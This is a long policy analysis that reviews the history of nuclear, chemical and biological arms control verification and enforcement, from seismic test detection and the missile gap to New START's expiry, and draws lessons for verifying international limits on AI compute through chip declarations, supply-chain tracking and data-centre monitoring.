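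The Americans also presented a theory of how a country could hide a nuclear test. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that an explosion in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock without crushing it. This would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton test could look like a one-kiloton test. Latter opposed a ban, but Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of one, presented the theory with him, so it was more than a political invention. Soviet scientists replied, incorrectly, that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

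Later estimates of the muffling effect were much lower. A 2012 US National Academies report, cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), gave a factor of 70 for the best recorded case, in salt, and 20 to 40 for hard rock. Digging a cavity to muffle a test was also difficult. In 1962 American engineers planned one for a test of only 100 tonnes, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building it. Daley notes that opponents of a ban could still stress the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and argue that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a ban.

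Politics also interrupted the talks directly. In 1960 the two sides came close to banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, although they still disagreed about inspections and smaller explosions. In August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, a decision that better seismographs could not have prevented.

### Project Vela and the number of inspections

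The United States responded to the detection problem by funding research in seismology. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme, raised this more than thirtyfold, according to Barth. It paid for about 125 standard seismic stations around the world, and their data later helped establish the theory of plate tectonics.

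The programme soon affected the negotiations. By 1962, newer records had cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 to about 40 a year, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. In 1961, the United States had asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. It lowered this to eight to ten in late 1962 and to seven by early 1963. Better measurement probably explains much of this change, though the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also made both sides more flexible.

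The Soviet offer hardly depended on seismology. Khrushchev proposed two or three inspections in 1962, much as his negotiators had in 1961, although in between they had refused to allow any. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. The Americans also wanted at least seven sealed automatic stations on Soviet soil, while the Soviets offered three. Daley points out that the two governments' inspection figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty each should accept, and that no technical expert had produced either figure.

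The United States and the Soviet Union were four inspections a year apart, but a compromise of five would probably not have been enough to secure a comprehensive ban. Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology did a great deal to prevent one, but they also report that Kennedy seemed to lack the Senate votes for it even if the Soviets had agreed on a number. Daley notes that inspection procedures and treaty language were in dispute too.

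### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time did not also demand a halt to underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days. The treaty had no provisions for inspections or monitoring, because each side assumed it could detect the forbidden tests from outside the other's territory.

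Leaving underground tests out of the treaty avoided the dispute over inspectors and still dealt with fallout, the public's main complaint. It also satisfied people who wanted testing to continue, including the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who made a large underground programme a condition of their support. Kennedy accepted this condition. Political will after the missile crisis made the treaty possible, and the available instruments largely determined which tests it banned.

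The arms race continued through underground testing after the partial ban. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Wiesner and York judged in 1964 that the ban only moderated the race, and if anything they overstated its effect.

Meanwhile, the instruments kept improving. Seismologists found that they often couldn't read the direction of the first movement, but that comparing the waves that travel deep through the Earth with those that spread along its surface worked well for telling explosions from earthquakes. When a shallow earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong deep waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. By the late 1960s, this and other advances had given the United States the monitoring ability it had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network.

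A comprehensive ban did not follow for almost 30 years. This delay is the best evidence in the history that a better instrument is not enough, but it doesn't show what might have happened if the discovery had come earlier. Researchers published important evidence for the new method in 1963, too late to affect talks between leaders who both appeared to favour a full ban. If they had published it two years earlier, it might have strengthened Kennedy's case in the Senate.

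### The threshold treaty and the Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. It took 16 years to come into force. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, attributes the delay to mistrust and allegations of cheating. Both countries nevertheless observed the treaty in the meantime.

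A measurement problem made such allegations easier. The surrounding rock affects how strongly an explosion shakes the ground and how far the waves travel. Richards and Zavales give formulas relating magnitude (*M*) to yield in kilotons (*Y*) at the main test sites: *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for Nevada and *M* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for a Soviet site in Kazakhstan. By these formulas, a Soviet test exactly at the limit would have a magnitude of about 6.1. Someone who applied the Nevada formula to that test would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons and wrongly accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit threefold.

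American and Soviet scientists worked on this problem together in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. The Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada that August, and the American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Besides using seismographs, both teams lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave a direct estimate of the yield. In 1990 the two governments signed a protocol allowing similar measurements of larger tests, and the treaty came into force.

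Political will had to change first, because neither country could measure the other's bomb from close by without an invitation. Once invited, the scientists could replace an argument about geology with a measurement. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, credit the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 with new procedures and a change in attitudes to Soviet compliance, but also see them as an example of how people can misuse technical arguments for a political agenda. On that reading, some demands for better measurement were a way to delay. Barth notes that the treaty itself restricted testing only marginally.

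### The Group of Scientific Experts and the comprehensive treaty

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing body, the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked on a complete ban. Its members designed a worldwide seismic network and tested it by exchanging real data. Their third large trial began in 1995. Planners expected a version with about 20 groups of instruments and 30 single stations to detect weaker events than the 1960 design could, even though the 1960 design called for far more posts.

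Governments negotiated because the Cold War ended, not because of the group's work. In 1992 the US Congress suspended testing, and President Clinton later gave up 15 tests that the law still allowed. Talks on a comprehensive treaty opened in January 1994 and ended in August 1996. Daley takes the group's two decades of work as evidence that shared technical testing can precede political agreement. That work probably also shortened the negotiations, since diplomats could adopt tested ideas instead of arguing over data from one explosion, as their predecessors had in 1958.

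The Geneva conference worked by consensus and failed to reach it. Determined supporters got around the consensus rule by taking the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly endorsed the treaty by 158 votes to 3 on 10 September 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

### A working network without inspectors

The treaty has still not come into force, although it had 188 signatories by September 2026 and Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it that July (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). All 44 states that had certain nuclear capabilities must ratify it first, and nine have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes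 to 48 in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification.

The treaty's monitoring system works anyway. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, had 307 of 337 planned facilities running in February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026). They record waves in the ground, sea and air and sample for radioactive particles. SWP says the network was designed to detect underground tests above one kiloton but can identify explosions as small as about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. Detecting the first did not prevent the other five, because North Korea was willing to be caught.

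A dispute over China shows that monitoring can leave a suspected test unresolved. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and of muffling the explosion in a cavity. The CTBTO had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, both far too small for it to determine their cause. According to SWP, the US estimated the yield at 10 tonnes, but it could have been 200 to 400 tonnes if a cavity in hard rock muffled the explosion. SWP thinks a nuclear test is a serious possibility, while the Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR can neither confirm nor refute it. Satellite pictures showed no sign of a test, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. China denies the charge and cites the CTBTO's findings.

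The treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it is in force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising an inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Governments could also arrange visits without the treaty. The Biden administration invited observers to the Nevada site, but China and Russia declined.

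Uncertainty matters more because the American moratorium allows tests if another state carries one out. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, citing Russian and Chinese tests that nobody can confirm or rule out. The moratorium has held so far, and by September 2026 his administration had taken no active steps towards a nuclear explosion.

### What counts as adequate verification

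Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (2003), on which Daley draws, follows these negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher argues that whether verification is "adequate" is a political judgement. Instruments have known detection limits and false alarm rates, which narrow the range of reasonable answers but don't settle the question. She also argues that American assumptions about verification shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. Treaties therefore depended on slowly building coalitions within and between states.

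The US government's definitions illustrate her point. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, Paul Nitze, an American negotiator in the 1980s, called verification effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation in time to respond. James Baker, as secretary of state, added that it should reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk. A network that misses explosions below 500 tonnes might meet Nitze's standard but fail Baker's. Even Nitze's standard requires a judgement about what is militarily significant. The National Academies thought that tests of between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help a country improve its warhead designs.

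The Senate's 1999 vote supports Gallagher's thesis, since monitoring was by then far better than the United States had wanted in 1963, yet many senators still found it inadequate. Project Vela counts against any version of her thesis that gives instruments no influence, because better data helped bring the American demand down from 20 inspections to seven. That was a large concession, although it did not produce a treaty.

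### What carries over to AI

The test ban supports the case for developing AI verification tools early. In 1963, leaders were interested in a ban, but the best method of identifying explosions was not ready. In 1994, negotiators could draw on 18 years of joint work. AI developers and governments may not have that long, since a rival's secret advance could matter within months. Daley therefore suggests short rounds of joint testing of verification tools, which could begin unofficially.

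However, agreements that cover only what is easy to see can shift activity to what they leave out. The 1963 treaty moved testing underground, and a limit on large AI training runs could similarly move effort to other ways of improving models. Daley notes that letting a model use more computing power while it answers a question can add abilities without a new training run.

Calibration will also be harder for AI. Scientists could measure how the rock in Kazakhstan carried shock waves and rely on the result for years. The link between computing power and an AI model's abilities changes whenever researchers find a more efficient training method, so a limit on computing power that made sense one year may be too loose the next.

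Inspectors could not mistake a natural feature for a large data centre, as seismologists can mistake an earthquake for a nuclear test. Checking how the owner uses the data centre would be harder than detecting a test, because a test sends seismic waves across borders, where any country can record them without permission. AI monitoring would therefore depend much sooner on access inside another country, which is the part of the test ban that governments have still not put into effect.

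The test ban is also weak evidence about whether states would give up something they still badly want. By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and it now spends $10 billion to $16 billion a year maintaining its warheads without nuclear explosions. SWP argues that the United States would lose the most if testing resumed, because China has data from only 45 tests and would learn more from new ones. The country that was ahead therefore had little to lose by stopping, which is not true of the leading AI developers.

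## What other arms control agreements show about monitoring and enforcement

Seismographs improved during the test ban negotiations, but leaders changed and crises came and went over the same period, so it is hard to say what the instruments achieved by themselves. Some other episodes separate monitoring from enforcement more clearly. In 1961 the United States gained excellent information about the Soviet Union with no agreement in force. The Biological Weapons Convention set rules but created no inspectorate. Under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, the two countries largely stayed within the limits for years after inspections had stopped.

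### The missile gap

By the end of the 1950s, many Americans expected the Soviet Union to pull far ahead in long-range missiles. Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*, written before satellites had photographed the Soviet bases, reported that the United States had three working intercontinental missiles and cited one Washington guess that the Soviet Union had ten. Both numbers were too small to matter much, but people feared that the gap would widen over the next few years.

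American satellites began returning film in August 1960. In June 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 missile launchers, and in September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had four, while the United States had about 40 missiles. The satellite evidence had removed the stated reason for building quickly, but the build-up continued, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

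Part of the explanation is that a photograph shows what a rival has, but not what it plans to build. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen the build-up, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. This was a convenient claim for him, and the Air Force had wanted even more missiles than it got. Still, a count of a rival's AI chips would also not show what the rival plans to build.

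The Soviet Union didn't hold back either after the Pentagon announced in October 1961 that the United States was well ahead. A year later it was putting missiles in Cuba, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Soviet leaders had other reasons for both decisions, so it's uncertain how much the announcement contributed. The American build-up might also have been larger without the satellites. But if it had been driven mainly by fear of an unseen rival, it should have slowed in 1961.

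### Counting silos in 1972

The first strategic arms agreements, signed in May 1972, relied on the same satellites. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide the weapons they were used to count.

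The two governments also set up a joint commission to discuss doubts about compliance. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that the treaties created no independent body to settle disputes or enforce the rules. Each government judged the other's compliance for itself and could leave a treaty if dissatisfied.

Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. The agreement froze the number of launchers, and both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile. The United States led in this technology and was reluctant to give it up, so better cameras might not have closed the loophole. Podvig and Woolf add that some of these treaties formalized force levels the two sides would probably have chosen anyway. Before the ABM Treaty, the US Senate had come close to cutting off funding for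 missile defences, and the Soviet Union had already scaled back its own.

The ABM Treaty required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, in violation of the treaty. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, note that American officials had thought such a breach very unlikely because the United States was almost certain to detect it. The Soviet Union built the radar there anyway, apparently because the site was convenient, and expected the American reaction to be tolerable.

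The radar had little military value, but the United States demanded its removal for more than six years and refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while it stood. Podvig and Woolf point out that the accusation also helped the Reagan administration defend its missile defence programme, which was itself incompatible with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. It did so without an order from any court or agency, because Soviet leaders had come to want the new treaty that the United States was withholding.

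### The missiles that both sides destroyed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further than the 1972 agreements, eliminating a whole class of weapon from both arsenals. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by the deadline in June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases and monitored missile factories.

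According to Podvig and Woolf, most experts think the treaty resulted from improved relations between the two countries rather than causing them. Inspection made it easier for governments that had already moved towards an agreement to accept one.

The ban had no end date, but inspections were set to end ten years after the last missiles were gone, and they stopped in 2001. Koch and colleagues observe that ten years had seemed ample when the treaty was new. In 2013 and 2014 the United States began accusing Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations too. It later said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit.

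Longer inspections might have helped settle the argument about range, but the American government was already convinced by its own intelligence. It lacked a response that would change Russian policy. Diplomacy failed, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. It tested a missile of the forbidden range the same month. China, which had never been a party, had built many such missiles, which gave American officials a second reason to leave.

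### Two bans, only one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole category of weapons but has no formal inspection system. Countries that suspect a breach can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) uses the convention as its example of an agreement that fails because it lacks verification. The Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme after signing, and defectors, not the treaty's procedures, exposed it.

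In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to investigate. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

The Soviet Union may have broken the Biological Weapons Convention partly out of fear that the United States was cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured American sites in 1991 and found none. If Soviet leaders shared his belief, inspections in both countries might have removed a reason to continue. But the leaders may equally have encouraged the belief to motivate their scientists. The United States had unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, but this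 did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors visit declared plants and check the destruction of stockpiles. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, and the accused country may not refuse it. Members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023.

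Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could not stop Syria from using chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American military action and gave up its declared chemicals, but it later used chemical weapons again. After inspectors established much of what had happened, the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection of another, the most intrusive kind the convention allows.

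The contrast between the two conventions suggests that verification helps, but other differences between them may also explain it. A militarily useful chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, whereas a small laboratory can grow dangerous germs and may have a good medical reason to. Governments therefore created an inspectorate for chemical weapons, which were easier to inspect. According to Wasil and colleagues, when governments discussed adding inspections to the biological treaty, the United States rejected a proposed method because it might expose proprietary information. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when fewer major powers still wanted the weapons it banned.

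Another difference is that the chemical treaty penalizes countries that stay outside it. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that the treaty bars members from selling certain industrially important chemicals to countries that have not joined. Vaynman and Volpe propose a comparable incentive for AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree on watermarks, distinct hardware or safety protocols to make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from lucrative markets. The proposal aims to make AI easier to monitor and gives companies a reason to accept monitoring, but the rival governments would first have to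 agree on the standards.

### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries monitored compliance through satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections. The inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. It said it would still keep to the treaty's limits.

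Russia more or less kept to New START's warhead limit for several years after inspections stopped, including during a war in which it and the United States were on opposite sides. In a January 2025 assessment quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the US State Department said that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads for parts of 2024, but it had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach. Satellites could still reveal large changes, and either country could have answered a build-up by loading more warheads onto its own missiles. Russia may also have had little use for more warheads while it was paying for a war.

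In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump first told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea. The United States never formally answered, and Trump later rejected it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day an American official, quoted by RFE/RL, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several. Better tools for monitoring Russia could not have resolved this objection, because it was about China's absence from the treaty.

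Nothing has replaced the treaty. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that the five established nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. He wants them to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

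### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US arms control agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when diplomats were arguing over the use of seismographs to detect nuclear tests. He thought the debate had concentrated on catching violations and neglected what would happen afterward. He argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government that expects to discourage, evade or withstand the reaction.

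Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, because people soon forget. The injured country might also overlook a breach if responding would threaten policies it cared about more. Roberts, who re-examined Iklé's article 40 years later, explains that Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than if there had been no agreement, for instance through a sustained military build-up against it.

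Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a government that gets away with it, and monitors catch nine cheats in ten. If the only response to detection is to restore the old balance, a cheater gains 10 one time in ten and loses nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 1. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A penalty of slightly more than 1.1 for each detected violation would cancel that gain, but someone has to be willing to impose it. Iklé warned that this meant a "double sacrifice", since the injured country would have to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous competition.

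The calculation assumes that the agreement itself is worth nothing to the cheater. In Gan's model of an AI pause, both countries prefer the pause to a race, so resuming the race is itself a punishment. Restoration can therefore deter a government that values the agreement, as the Soviet government valued a new treaty by 1989. It does little to deter one that signed under pressure or would rather be racing.

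Sometimes a country harmed by a violation cannot even restore the balance. Roberts notes that the United States was not going to respond to Russian biological weapons by rebuilding an arsenal it had chosen to abandon. A government that had renounced some dangerous kind of AI because it thought nobody could control it would be in the same position.

### Iraq and North Korea

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks their nuclear material. These checks are known as safeguards. Unlike the US–Soviet commissions, the agency's board can formally declare a country in violation, as it did with Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993 (*Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*). The agency cannot impose sanctions or send troops, so it reports violations to the Security Council.

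In Iraq, monitoring failed first, because inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The programme was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council then ordered Iraq to disarm, kept it under sanctions and created a special commission with far wider powers of inspection. The Council stayed united for a few years, but Roberts describes how some members became eager to trade in Iraqi oil again, while American leaders hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein lost power, even if inspectors cleared the country.

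That hint weakened the case for complying, because a country has less reason to admit inspectors if it expects the same treatment either way. The inspectors left in 1998 and returned only in late 2002. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes years before. Iklé had worried that nobody would respond to a violation, but in this case the response was overwhelming and based on a wrong judgement.

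Monitoring worked in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared a small quantity of plutonium, and the IAEA's laboratory analysis showed that it must have produced more. That left 14 years to respond before the country's first nuclear test. But responding was difficult because China opposed sanctions and a war could have devastated South Korea.

In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern reactors, 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year and normal relations. Dorn and Fulton (1997), in *Securing Compliance with Disarmament Treaties*, call these terms "bountiful incentives". Roberts reports that the chief American negotiator also credited sanctions with an important part in the deal. Enforcement kept the programme frozen for about eight years, until the deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly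 enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

Koch and colleagues think the balance of stakes may explain such outcomes better than anything else. They studied Iraq, North Korea, the Krasnoyarsk radar and Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. In three of the four, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Britain and France had the right to enforce German disarmament, but by 1927 they were tired of doing so.

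Roberts adds that a breach in one region may pose little threat to countries in another. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's weapons, as did East Asian governments in Iraq's. Evidence from a single government also carries less weight abroad, since many American allies had come to distrust American accusations. That distrust is a practical argument for an international body that can judge evidence, even if it can't punish anyone.

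Iraq and North Korea were much weaker than the countries trying to restrain them. An agreement on advanced AI would have to restrain the United States and China, which both hold vetoes in the UN Security Council. Neither could expect the Council to act against the other, so enforcement would depend on what each could do or withhold on its own. The Krasnoyarsk dispute is a closer and more hopeful precedent for that situation than Iraq.

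### Gray's paradox

The British-American strategist Colin Gray doubted that monitoring and enforcement mattered much. In *House of Cards* (1992), which Koch and colleagues quote, he argued that serious arms control agreements are "achievable only between states who do not need them". The hostility that makes countries need limits also makes them refuse limits, so the countries that can agree easily are friendly ones that were not going to fight anyway.

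Much of the record fits the paradox that arms control is easiest to agree on when it is least needed. The 1972 agreements largely left alone the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union most wanted, the deepest cuts followed the thaw under Gorbachev, and New START lapsed as relations worsened. Koch and colleagues accept that the paradox "may well be at work", and they found that deterring a determined violator was close to impossible.

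Yet hostile rivals can still share an interest in avoiding a particular danger or expense. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* calls arms control a possible "cooperative bright spot" in a rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War when they signed the 1972 agreements. A defender of Gray's paradox could reply that they agreed only on what neither badly needed, but if every successful agreement counts as one that nobody needed, no evidence could refute the paradox.

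New START is better evidence, because relations between its members changed while its limits stayed the same. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, when they were on fairly good terms, and the limits broadly held through four years of war in Ukraine. An agreement signed when relations are good can evidently restrain countries after relations worsen, at least for a while. So Gray is right about when governments are likely to sign agreements, but too pessimistic about what they gain from them.

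### The cases side by side

| Case | What outsiders could observe | Who could respond | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1961 | Missile bases, by satellite | Each rival, with no agreement | US build-up continued |
| 1972 agreements | Silos and radars, by satellite | Each party, by protesting or leaving | Launchers levelled off, warheads multiplied |
| INF Treaty | Bases, factories and destruction of missiles, with inspections until 2001 | Each party | 2,692 missiles destroyed, then a disputed breach and collapse in 2019 |
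| Biological weapons | Very little without defectors | Security Council, subject to veto | Soviet programme grew in secret |
| Chemical weapons | Declared stocks and plants | Member states and Security Council | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cheated |
| New START | Forces by satellite, with inspections until 2020 | Each party | Limits broadly held until 2026, with no successor |
| Iraq | Declared sites before 1991, far more afterwards | Security Council and United States | Programme ended, followed by a war on mistaken grounds |
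| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium production, by 1992 | Security Council, United States and neighbours | Freeze for eight years, then a bomb |

Eight cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion, and they are not independent. The United States took part in all of them and the Soviet Union or Russia in most, so a single change, such as Gorbachev's rise to power, affected several cases at once. The last two rows describe attempts to stop a weaker country from arming, which is a different problem from slowing a race between equals.

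The choice of cases also biases the comparison. The table includes these cases because monitoring and enforcement varied among them, and because a dispute or a collapse left plenty of evidence. Koch and colleagues concede that their own four cases may be a skewed sample, since all involved violations, though they reply that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare. Deterrence leaves less evidence. If a government considered cheating but decided against it because of inspections, historians may never find out, and the inspections will seem less effective than they were. The table also omits races that nobody managed to limit. Including them would make arms control of every kind look weaker, whatever instruments were available.

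## What compute verification can establish so far

An outside observer can find the largest AI data centres but has trouble telling what the chips inside them are doing. Satellites had a similar limit in 1972, when they counted missile silos but not warheads.

Under an agreement like the one Daley imagined, the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it kept to the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are any unknown ones. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Inspectors could look for answers in five steps: declaration, comparison with outside evidence, recording, recomputation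 and investigation.

### Declaring chips and sites

Each country would start by listing its AI chips, the data centres that hold them and the large jobs they run. The list would give inspectors specific claims to check, though it would prove nothing by itself. Leaving a large data centre off the list would be a violation, whatever the data centre was used for.

Baker and colleagues consider chip locations less sensitive than records of how the chips are used, which would include a company's models and algorithms. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations of chip locations need no new technology, so governments could exchange them as soon as they agreed to.

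Governments would first have to decide which chips and jobs to cover. Baker and colleagues focus on jobs that would use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch much smaller data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. A lower threshold would catch more violations but also subject more universities and ordinary businesses to inspection, and technical tools can't determine how much of that intrusion is worth accepting.

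### Comparing the declarations with outside evidence

Inspectors would then check each list against supply records and their own observations. The supply chain makes this easier because few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at these companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

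Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, located data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so governments with inspection rights and intelligence agencies should do considerably better.

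Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Just 20 sites of that size could hold 200,000 unrecorded chips, and smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips will be the first verification task to become unworkable. Yet the eight proposed international agreements they reviewed focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones.

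If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Smuggling would undermine this tracking, and it matters more when a violation needs fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay before a server receives an answer puts an upper limit on its distance from the chip. The chips would first need better protection for the secret keys they use to sign their answers.

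Using outside evidence exposes few secrets, because most of it is already visible to outsiders, but it leaves wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading AI developers use, with a 90% range for each. Governments would have to decide how many unaccounted-for chips to tolerate, because any agreement that allowed none would fail immediately.

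### Recording what the chips do

Inspectors can learn little about what a data centre computes from its location. To record its computations, they could use security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables or sensors that measure physical signals such as electric current.

Security features inside a chip can give the most detailed evidence. The chip could sign a certificate stating which program and data produced a result. But inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that current versions of these features offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks. They are also typically unsuitable for the largest models. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing just four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion.

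A network tap copies some of the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Traffic inside the data centre is much heavier. According to Baker and colleagues' figures, a single tap there could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic.

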